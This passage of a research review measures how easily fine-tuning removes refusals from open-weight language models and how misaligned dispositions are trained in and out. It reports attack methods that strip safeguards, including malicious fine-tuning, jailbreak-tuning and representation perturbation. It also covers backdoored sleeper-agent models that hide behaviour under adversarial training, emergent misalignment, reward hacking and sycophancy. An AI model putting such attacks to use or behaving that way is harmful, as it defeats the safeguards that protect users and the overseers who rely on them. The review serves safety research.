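Removal cost is the smallest budget B at which S(B) reaches the chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is a harmfulness of 0.7 and the budget is 1,000 examples. If the test gives 0.8, the removal cost is at most 1,000 examples, though it might be only 10. A result of 0.5 is less conclusive, because it shows only that the attacks in the suite need more than 1,000 examples, and an untried attack could need fewer.

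The best argument for this approach is that a company about to publish a model's weights needs to know what someone with a given amount of data and computation could turn the model into. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing open-weight models with and without adversarial pressure, found no public sign that the leading developers of such models run rigorous safety evaluations.

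A fixed budget also makes very different attacks comparable. Some attacks perturb the model's internal activations rather than its weights, so a count of gradient steps can't measure them. But a judge can score the model's answers after any attack, and the tester can take the worst result across all attacks.

Whether to report the worst result depends on the threat. Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish the risk that an average user removes the safeguards by accident from the risk that some attacker removes them on purpose. An average over several attacks is informative about accidents, but only the maximum matters for deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

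### TamperBench

TamperBench, the suite that Hossain and colleagues built, is the most thorough attempt at a worst case. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences. They used nine attacks:

- Two fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, one with all the weights and one with LoRA. They simulate a customer who damages the safeguards by accident.
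- Three fine-tune it on harmful examples, with all the weights, with LoRA, or with the examples translated into French.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with a jailbreak prompt.
- One leaves the weights unchanged and perturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples and ran for 16 to 1,024 steps. An automated search ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, varying the learning rate, step count and other settings, for a total of 6,720 training runs. The attack on internal representations used one fixed configuration because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

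Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful trial from each set of 40 that met their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. The search optimized only for harmfulness, so it probably used some of its trials on settings that break the model. A search that accounted for the limit might find somewhat more harmful models with the same 40 trials.

The harmfulness score is StrongREJECT, which is 0 for a refusal and 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer. After the malicious attacks, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 10% of requests, and its answers averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness on five-point scales. The two ratings average about 0.95 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying that by 0.90, the share of requests the model answered, gives its average score of 0.85.

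For each of the 21 models, at least one attack within the capability limit raised the score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are too close together to be of much use for ranking the models, since all of them are near the maximum at this budget.

With 40 trials each, the malicious fine-tuning attacks also did about equally well. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 across models, full fine-tuning 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, while the other three attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. In a smaller test with 64 harmful examples and 30 trials, larger models were no more resistant. Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B.

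### Base models as a control

TamperBench includes both base models and their post-trained versions, which gives a rough control for removal. If the two behave alike after the same attack, the attack has removed whatever refusal post-training installed.

The harmfulness scores point in opposite directions in the two main families. These are the averages over the malicious attacks, as scored by a small model that Hossain and colleagues used as a second judge:

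| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training seems to have made Qwen3 harder to corrupt and Llama easier, though at 8 billion parameters, answer quality explains most of the gap between the base and post-trained versions in both families. After the attacks, the refusal rates were 10% for both versions of Llama 3 8B, and 10% and 11% for the base and post-trained Qwen3 8B, so almost no measurable trace of the installed refusal remained.

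The smaller models also differed from their base versions in refusal rate, again in opposite directions. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 4B refused 15% of requests and its base version 9%, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 1B refused 12% and its base version 20%. Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly how much safety training Qwen3 received, so it is hard to tell whether the six-point difference for Qwen3 4B reflects a more durable disposition or something else about its training.

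### The capability limit and the judge

The results would be much less informative without the capability limit, as Qwen3 8B's fall from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro shows. Even loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, most clearly for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B. The choice of MMLU-Pro matters less, because attacks that lowered that score by at least 10% also lowered scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

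To save computation, Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to check whether an attack stayed within the limit. For a model that answers 45% of them correctly, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the limit allows a drop of 4.5 points. With 40 trials to choose from, an attack whose true drop is slightly over the limit could pass by chance.

The other weakness is that the limit compares the attacked model with the model just before the attack, so damage done by a defence doesn't count. The published version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the shortfall came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%. After the malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.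 S(B) includes only this benefit, so a summary of TAR also needs to report the lower MMLU-Pro score.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence that alternates between simulating an attack of several hundred steps and training the model to stay safe when the resulting weight change is added. After a real attack, the judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, gave the worst harmfulness rating to 51% of answers from a model with ordinary safety training and 21% of those from a model trained with PATCHER, averaged across three sets of requests.

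The paper repeated the scoring with four other AI judges. PATCHER still did better with every judge, but its lead shrank from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, for instance, the two rates were 22% and 17%. The attack, models and budget were the same, so fixed-budget scores are comparable only when they come from the same judge.

### A defence that works at one budget

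Many papers that propose defences assume a weaker attacker than TamperBench does. To see how much this matters, Hossain and colleagues also ran a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They searched for the strongest version of this attack on each undefended model, tuned two defences against it, and then searched again on the defended models.

Booster, one of the defences, trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning improves its harmful answers as little as possible. On Qwen3 8B, tuning Booster lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82.

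Tuning Booster cuts harmfulness by seven eighths against the weak attack, but Booster doesn't work against the strong one, so a paper that tested only one of them could truthfully report either success or failure. The result against the weak attack may be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and can screen customers' data and limit their training, but it doesn't help a company that publishes its weights.

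The amount of data has a similar but smaller effect. Hossain and colleagues based their LoRA attack on an earlier design with 64 harmful examples. With 70 trials on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best runs scored around 0.63 with 64 examples and around 0.70 with 3,000. Multiplying the data by 47 added only about 0.07, which suggests that very few examples are enough to cause most of the damage.

Two thousand steps of fine-tuning with one set of settings can be a weaker test than a few hundred steps with a search over settings. In PATCHER's own tests, the default attack ran for 2,000 steps, nearly twice TamperBench's maximum, but at a single low learning rate. At five times that rate, the attack success rate for PATCHER rose above 60% with LoRA, and the result was similar with full fine-tuning. The overall success rate also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes,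 and was 4.0% with one optimiser and 44.9% with another. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports all of this, but its headline comparison uses the default settings.

### Averages, seeds and claimed step counts

The original evaluation of TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an attacker with limited computation, for example 500 fine-tuning steps. The paper's revised version tests up to 26 attacks that differ in learning rate, optimiser, dataset, batch size and training method, and averages the results. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant biology, the model with TAR averaged 35.2% after the attacks. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and guessing would give 25%.

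An average of 35.2% could hide attacks that fully succeeded, since it is roughly what would result if 20 of the 26 attacks failed completely and the other six restored everything. The paper reports that TAR held up less well against LoRA-style attacks and some unfamiliar learning rates, which are the attacks an attacker would choose. TamperBench also reports an average over malicious attacks, but it does so alongside the maximum, as a guide to how much searching an attacker would need.

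TAR's results were weaker for refusal. After five different attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded on average 63.9% of the time against the model with TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that such results can be fragile even without a new kind of attack. Besides TAR, they retested RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful content into noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeated runs gave the same result. When Qi, Wei and colleagues turned on random shuffling and ran the attack five times, with the model, data and other settings unchanged, some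 runs broke the defence. Results also changed when they used different training software, slightly adjusted the attack's settings, or altered the prompt format used in the test.

*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise defence, acknowledges part of this problem in an appendix. It reports that, at the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes over the data with one random seed but failed within one pass with another. The main results used a single seed, and the paper gives this sensitivity as the reason for not reporting averages.

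A recent comparison shows that the number of seeds, and the way of combining them, can decide which defence wins. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested RepNoise against a new defence called BECON, with the same attack and three seeds. These are the harmfulness scores at one of the two settings it tried, where lower is better:

| Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Worst |
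|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 46.2 |
| BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 34.3 |

On the first seed alone, RepNoise looks more than three times as good as BECON. Averaged over the three seeds, the two are practically tied, and in the worst case BECON is clearly better. The worst case is the relevant figure because an attacker can rerun a failed attack with a new seed, but three seeds are probably too few to find it.

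Problems like these help to explain why developers claim resistance to more fine-tuning steps than outsiders confirm. The TAR paper first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks, but Qi, Wei and colleagues broke the defence with 1,000 steps. The revised paper claims resistance to attacks of "hundreds of steps". The pattern seems to be general. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in independent tests the best defences withstand several hundred.

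When a new paper retests an older defense, it can also make that defense look weaker than it is. In PATCHER's main comparison, the model trained with TAR complied with 91% of AdvBench requests after the attack, while the model with ordinary safety training complied with 56%. But the starting model had no safety training, and TAR is meant to reinforce refusals that a model already has. The ordinary model got 15,000 steps of safety training, while the TAR model got 250 rounds of TAR's own procedure. TAR may therefore have scored badly because the training never properly installed refusal, not because the attack removed it easily. On Llama 3 8B, the paper used the version of TAR that its developers had released, and TAR did better than ordinary training (81% compliance against 91%). A retest should always report the refusal rate both before and after the attack.

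The main evaluations differ in nearly every respect that affects the result:

| Evaluation | Budget | Score | Capability check | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperBench | 1,350 examples, up to 1,024 steps | StrongREJECT, worst case | MMLU-Pro, at most a 10% relative drop | 40 trials per fine-tuning attack and model |
| TAR's revised tests | 500 steps by default | Accuracy on weapons-related questions, average | MMLU before the attack | Up to 26 chosen attacks, three seeds |
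| Qi, Wei and colleagues on TAR | 1,000 steps | Accuracy on the same questions | Side effects of the defence | Six configurations, several seeds |
| PATCHER's main test | 2,000 steps, 200 harmful examples among 1,000 | Share of answers with the worst rating, average | School mathematics after the attack | One configuration, five seeds |

### One point on a curve

A score at one budget gives only one point on S(B), the score as a function of budget B. Two models could both score 0.85 after 1,000 steps even if one lost its refusals by step 10 and the other by step 900. Removing the second model's refusals would have taken ninety times as many steps, but the benchmark would rank the two equally.

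Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, try to solve this by scoring the whole attack. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and multiply its safety by its capability each time. Safety is the error rate on the biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The area under the resulting curve is the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

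TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from the first step to the last

The score multiplies safety by capability at each step, so a model can't score well by being safe at one time and capable at another. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety over the attack but only 0.144 for capability, and it came last of the 11 models.

As a measure of removal cost, the TRI loses much of the information in the curve. A model that holds a product of 0.5 for half the attack and 0.1 for the rest gets the same score as one that stays at 0.3 throughout. General ability also raises the score. The best model was Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which has no special defence, with a TRI of 0.358. A Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training got 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B got 0.316. With 100 questions per test and slightly different starting models, the difference between the two Llama scores is too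 small to show that the defence had any effect. In addition, the safety half of the score measures knowledge rather than a disposition.

Reporting the whole curve would be better than reducing it to one number. TamperBench could produce a rough version from runs it has already done, because its search tries six step limits, from 16 to 1,024. The best score within each limit would show roughly how many steps it takes to break down refusal. But the 40 trials are spread over six limits, so each point would be based on only about seven runs. A proper curve would need a separate search at each limit.

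### What a suite for installation would contain

All of these suites measure removal. An equivalent suite for installation would fix what a developer may spend and report how much of the disposition results:

I(B) = the highest refusal rate on harmful requests that any tested method reaches at a cost of at most B, with capability intact and harmless requests still answered

The condition about harmless requests, which rules out a model that refuses everything, has no counterpart in removal. The condition would be easy to add to TamperBench, because its software already includes XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

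The choice of starting models would be harder, because a raw base model can look safe only because it follows instructions badly. PATCHER's experiments avoid this by first training base models on ordinary instructions, which produces models that follow requests but have had no safety training. An installation suite could start from models like these.

The methods would include supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, each with full fine-tuning and LoRA. Each method would get as many trials as each attack does in the removal suite. Since a developer needs only one method that works, the suite would report the best result, just as a removal suite reports the most successful attack. It would also need several budgets, to show whether less training would be enough. Ordinary safety training in the PATCHER experiments took 15,000 steps, or 60,000 examples counting repeats, and the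 paper doesn't report whether a tenth of that would have produced the same refusal rate.

TamperBench can already search over a defence's own settings, which for Booster include the number of safety examples (2,500, 5,000 or 10,000). The search currently selects the version that best survives an attack, but it could instead select the one that reaches 95% refusal with the fewest resources. These goals may well conflict. In the PATCHER experiments, ordinary safety training took 1 hour of computing time, the faster version of PATCHER took 1.55 hours and Booster took 3.32. Developers can use extra resources during installation to try to make a disposition harder to remove later, so a suite should report the resources needed to reach a refusal rate separately from those needed to make it last.

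Refusal is also only one disposition. To test whether trained-in values in general are easier to remove than to install, both suites would need versions for other dispositions, such as flattery or risk aversion, with a judge for each. StrongREJECT can't score those, and the capability limit might need to change too. A model trained to take more risks could lose points on a reasoning test because it guesses more often, without having lost any ability to reason.

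## Experiments that train a disposition in and then out

No suite exists for installation, so the best evidence on how hard it is to install and remove a disposition comes from a few experiments that trained one into a model and then trained it out again. Ji and colleagues installed safe behaviour in pre-trained models and then removed it. Most later experiments gave a safety-trained model a harmful disposition and then restored its good behaviour. In both designs, removal returns the model to behaviour it had already learned. Easy removal could therefore mean that trained-in values are fragile, or only that relearning old behaviour is easier than learning new behaviour.

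### The elasticity theorem

Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pre-trained behaviour under further fine-tuning. They divide it into resistance, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency to return faster the further a model has moved from that behaviour.

Their theory treats a model as a compressor, which needs fewer bits for text it expects. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a small amount of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, adjusted so that the two are comparable. The theorem is

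dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with both rates positive

where l = |D₃| / |D₂| is much less than 1 and k = |D₁| / |D₂| is much greater than 1. The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, adding a little new data worsens the model's grip on the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

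The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets at once. Developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent data can influence the model far out of proportion to its size. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses account for much of the probability. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the theory's main limitation.

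Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem compares how fast a model loses two datasets, not the cost of installing a disposition with the cost of removing it. The result also depends only on the size of the datasets, so a harmful disposition installed with a few thousand examples should be just as fragile as a good one installed with the same number.

### Comparing losses forwards and backwards

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models for one pass over a dataset, saving a checkpoint after each third of it. Each checkpoint answered a set of held-out prompts. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, which they called "forward alignment", and the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers, which they called "inverse alignment". They treated the direction with the lower training loss as the easier one.

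The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The size of the gap varied enormously:

| Dataset | Model | Checkpoints | Inverse loss | Forward loss | Forward higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 | 27% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 | 42% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 | 0.1% |
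| Safety | Llama 2 13B | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 | 0.3% |
| Safety | Llama 3 8B | 2 and 3 | 0.2008 | 0.2427 | 21% |

On the safety data, the set most relevant to values, the gap was below 6% in seven of the nine comparisons.

A more serious problem is that the two directions have different target datasets. The average loss on a set of answers has two parts:

loss = entropy of the answers + KL(answers || model)

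The entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are even to the model that wrote them. Only the KL divergence depends on how far the model being trained is from its target. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's answers have an entropy of 0.14 and the later one's 0.18, perhaps because the later answers are more varied. If the divergence is 0.02 in both directions, the losses (entropy plus divergence) are 0.16 and 0.20. These are close to the losses in the first row of the table, even though the distance to the target is the same in both directions.

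The published losses are raw, so they can't separate difficulty from the predictability of the answers. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on fresh answers of its own would correct for predictability, much as the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues subtracts the final test loss. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites the raw losses as confirming that the two directions differ in difficulty, but they can't establish that.

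### Rebound

Ji and colleagues measured behaviour directly in the rebound experiment. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were safe and unsafe answers in one version of the experiment, and favourable and unfavourable film reviews in the other.

Models with more positive training scored higher at first, dropped faster once the negative training began, and ended up lower. Their curves therefore cross those of models with less positive training, which implies that, for a low enough threshold, more positive training reduced the amount of negative training needed to reach it. The faster drop alone wouldn't show this. If one model falls from 95% to 60% after 200 examples and another falls from 80% to 60% after the same number, the first drops faster, but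 both need 200 examples to reach 60%.

Guo and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Their models trained on 10,000 refusals retained the behavior somewhat better than those trained on 256. They used harmless data on instruction-tuned models, while Ji and colleagues used directly opposed data on base models. Either difference might explain the disagreement, so it is unclear how general rebound is.

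Ji and colleagues also found that the initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models (they compared 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. Both results fit the theory, since extra pre-training increases k, but they concern the speed of the fall, not the number of examples needed to reach a fixed threshold.

A newer theory makes rebound work in both directions. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current state. In the simplest case,

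rebound = −p × c₊ + (1 − p) × c₋

where p is the probability of an aligned answer, and c₊ and c₋ measure how narrow the model's aligned and non-aligned answers are. Narrowness is the sum of the squared token probabilities, so it is 1 if the model always uses the same token and close to 0 if it spreads its choices widely.

If both kinds of answer are equally narrow at 0.5, the rebound is −0.45 (away from alignment) when p = 0.95 and +0.45 (towards alignment) when p = 0.05. But refusals tend to reuse a few stock phrases, while harmful answers vary. If c₊, the narrowness of refusals, is 0.5 and c₋, the narrowness of harmful answers, is 0.1, the rebounds become −0.47 and +0.07. A disposition to refuse would then be much easier to reverse than a disposition to comply, because the model words its refusals so uniformly. If this is right, developers could make refusals more durable by varying their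 wording.

The derivation assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report that experiments with more and less diverse data fit the prediction. In tests of safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment, they also found that models relearned alignment faster than they had first learned it. The ten-example repairs by Guo and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how much training it takes to install refusal the first time.

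### Why 6,000 in and 120 out is not a ratio of 50

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to some of 44 unrelated test prompts. They then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, the rate of malicious answers was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer.

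The paper gives this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples each make 140, and its summary table lists 200. The ratio of installation to removal is therefore 50, 43 or 30, depending on the count.

None of these is a measured asymmetry, because nobody showed that installation needed 6,000 examples. That was the size of the dataset Betley and colleagues used when they discovered the effect. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples (4,500) were insecure. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% (1,500) was enough. The good examples in each mixture presumably worked against the bad ones, so even fewer bad examples might have been enough on their own.

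Checkpoints from other models also suggest that much of the bad data is unnecessary. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained open models on 5,400 insecure-code examples in batches of 128. They looked for the last checkpoint at which a model was no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 examples. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, this checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, or about 1,000 to 4,600 examples. These figures mark when misalignment started to be detectable, not when it reached full strength, but they show that a dataset can contain several times as many examples as a disposition needs to emerge.

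The removal figure has the opposite problem, since 35 steps may be too few. Wang and colleagues also tested a broader set of bad behaviours. All of these behaviours declined during the secure-code training, but some had not returned to baseline after 180 steps (720 examples). If removal means full recovery on every measure, the ratio of installation examples to removal examples would be below about 8, even if installation did take 6,000 examples.

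The data used for removal also affected which behaviors the training removed. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice reduced the main score to 0.5% in 35 steps, nearly as low as with secure code. But at the end of training, this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had mostly removed the broad disposition but left more of the narrow habit, so removing one does not take the same amount of training as removing the other.

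Removal with unrelated data seems to work in other models too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) crossed 12 misaligning datasets with 12 realigning ones on Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Broad misalignment was low after most of the realigning runs, whatever data had caused it.

Reversal may be quick partly because all these models had already learned to behave well. Wang and colleagues misaligned both the ordinary GPT-4o and a version without safety training, and the two became about equally misaligned, but the published reversal used only the ordinary version. If the version without safety training took much longer to recover, that would suggest that quick reversal depends on earlier alignment.

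### How few models acquire the disposition

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with two random seeds each. The effect replicated in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one seed. The other seven did not become misaligned, so there would have been nothing to reverse. Susceptibility rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B have more than 200 billion parameters.

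Removal cost can be measured only in models where installation worked, which creates a selection effect, because these models may differ from others in ways that also affect removal. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, for example, models that started out better aligned lost more of their alignment, even after controlling for size. Those models might also regain it faster.

These results are for insecure code, and other data may install the disposition more easily. The installation cost also depends heavily on the learning rate. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its skill at the training task. The cost measured at that rate would be much higher, or infinite if the model never reached the threshold.

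### The same amount of data in both directions

The cleanest comparison by example count comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), who used equal amounts of data for installation and removal. Their paper, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studies whether models can describe their own misalignment. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct answers. Separately, they trained on 6,000 insecure-code examples, then on 6,000 secure ones. Every run made three passes over its data.

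Judged by harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, removal was usually incomplete:

| Model and data | Before | Misaligned | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

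With the trivia data, the full model lost 85% of its added harmfulness, while the mini model lost only about 15%. The nano model trained on code didn't improve at all. If removal generally took much less data than installation, an equal amount should have been more than enough.

The scoring makes these results look worse than those of Wang and colleagues. Vaugrante and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept only the most harmful answer to each. The main test of Wang and colleagues measured an average rate on milder prompts. Keeping the worst of ten answers can easily reveal a disposition that is almost gone by the average rate. For example, a model that answers harmfully 5% of the time would give at least one harmful answer in ten about 40% of the time.

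The models' descriptions of themselves recovered further than their behaviour did. On a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, their average self-assessment was 0.04 before training, 0.53 after misalignment and 0.19 after realignment, a recovery of about 69%, compared with about 45% for harmfulness. Measuring removal by asking the models would therefore have underestimated how much misalignment was left to remove.

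A comparison that uses equal data can still be unfair, because one training method may suit installation and another removal. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four safety-trained models. One form of preference training was the most effective at making the models unsafe, while direct preference optimization (DPO) was the most effective at restoring safety but also reduced general capability. A study that used either method in both directions would have favoured one direction.

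Their results also point the opposite way from the one-example repairs in *Safety at One Shot*. With LoRA, 13 harmful examples were enough to make three of the four models much less safe, while training on public preference datasets of 500 and 950 examples restored safety only partially. *Safety at One Shot* selected its one example carefully, which may explain much of the difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues also repeated the cycle of attack and repair, and found that both became harder over successive rounds. A single cycle therefore can't show how much training an attack or a repair will need in later rounds.

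### Response length and repeated cycles

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also trained a model back and forth, and found that a superficial property of the data could produce an apparent asymmetry. They used Qwen2.5 14B Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One sequence trained the model on risky, then safe, then risky data, and the other on safe, then risky, then safe data. They tested both a rank-1 LoRA and a larger one.

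At first, the results seemed to confirm the common view. Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, and training on safe advice reversed this within about 40 examples. The model then stayed aligned even when it was trained on the risky advice again.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again, and the paper's abstract reports that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. The paper doesn't give a new example count to replace the 40, so the result is better evidence against that figure than for any other.

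Length could distort the count in at least two ways. A longer answer contains more tokens, so 40 safe examples may have involved much more training than 40 risky ones. The model may also have learned to write long answers, and a change of style could suppress misaligned answers without changing the disposition behind them. Matching lengths controls for both explanations but doesn't show which one was right.

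This result comes from one model and a test of eight questions with 50 answers each. But the artefact could easily affect other studies, because careful answers are often longer than careless ones. For example, Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment with both secure code and health advice, and it would be useful to check whether either worked as quickly after matching for length.

Rao and colleagues also found that gradients were smaller during training on safe data, and suggested that the model might be resisting misalignment. But as with the losses reported by Ji and colleagues, the two phases used different text, so the smaller gradients could reflect the length or predictability of the text instead of resistance to misalignment.

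### Path dependence

If training leaves lasting traces, restoring the original settings may not restore a model's original state. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested this with β, a DPO setting that balances fitting the preference data against staying close to the starting model. One set of Mistral 7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01.

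Both sets finished at the same setting but behaved differently. On a few logic questions, the models' average margin in favour of the correct answer was +0.29 after the direct path and −0.12 after the indirect one. The margin was higher after the direct path in all five seeds. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, and a test that makes fewer assumptions gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can produce with five pairs.

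The experiment can't show that the higher β caused the difference, because the indirect path was also twice as long. A third set of models, trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, would have separated the two explanations. The clearest result also concerns a capability rather than a disposition. The measure closest to a disposition, resistance to agreeing with false claims, fell from −0.75 to −1.71, but this is weak evidence because p = 0.109 and there were only two test questions.

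The experiment is mainly a reason to record a model's training history when measuring how hard a disposition is to remove, because two models with the same final settings, and perhaps the same refusal rate, could respond differently to the next round of training.

### Dispositions that survived further training

The best-known case of difficult removal is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe while keeping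 the behaviour.

Installing a backdoor can take little data, as Souly and colleagues showed with 250 documents. The two results suggest that a disposition can sometimes be easier to install than to remove, though they come from different models and different backdoors. The difficulty of removal also depends on whether the person attempting it knows the trigger. Ordinary safety training contains few or no examples with the trigger, so it does little to train directly against the behaviour that the trigger sets off. Someone who knew the trigger could train against that behaviour directly, and might need far less training to remove it.

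Later researchers have built open versions of these models, which makes the question easier to study. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined one based on Llama 2 7B that repeats a hostile phrase when the prompt starts with a marker for deployment. The detection method's top-ranked results were phrases about being deployed, close to the real trigger, but none set off the behaviour. The experiment tested only detection, so it is still unclear whether training on these phrases would remove the backdoor or just teach the model to distinguish them from the real trigger.

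A disposition can also survive without a hidden trigger. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, installed four kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then applied consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated samples, usually with its own answers as the targets. These are the shares of runs in which the bad behaviour became less common:

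| Installed behaviour | Runs | Share reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 175 | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | 174 | 25% |

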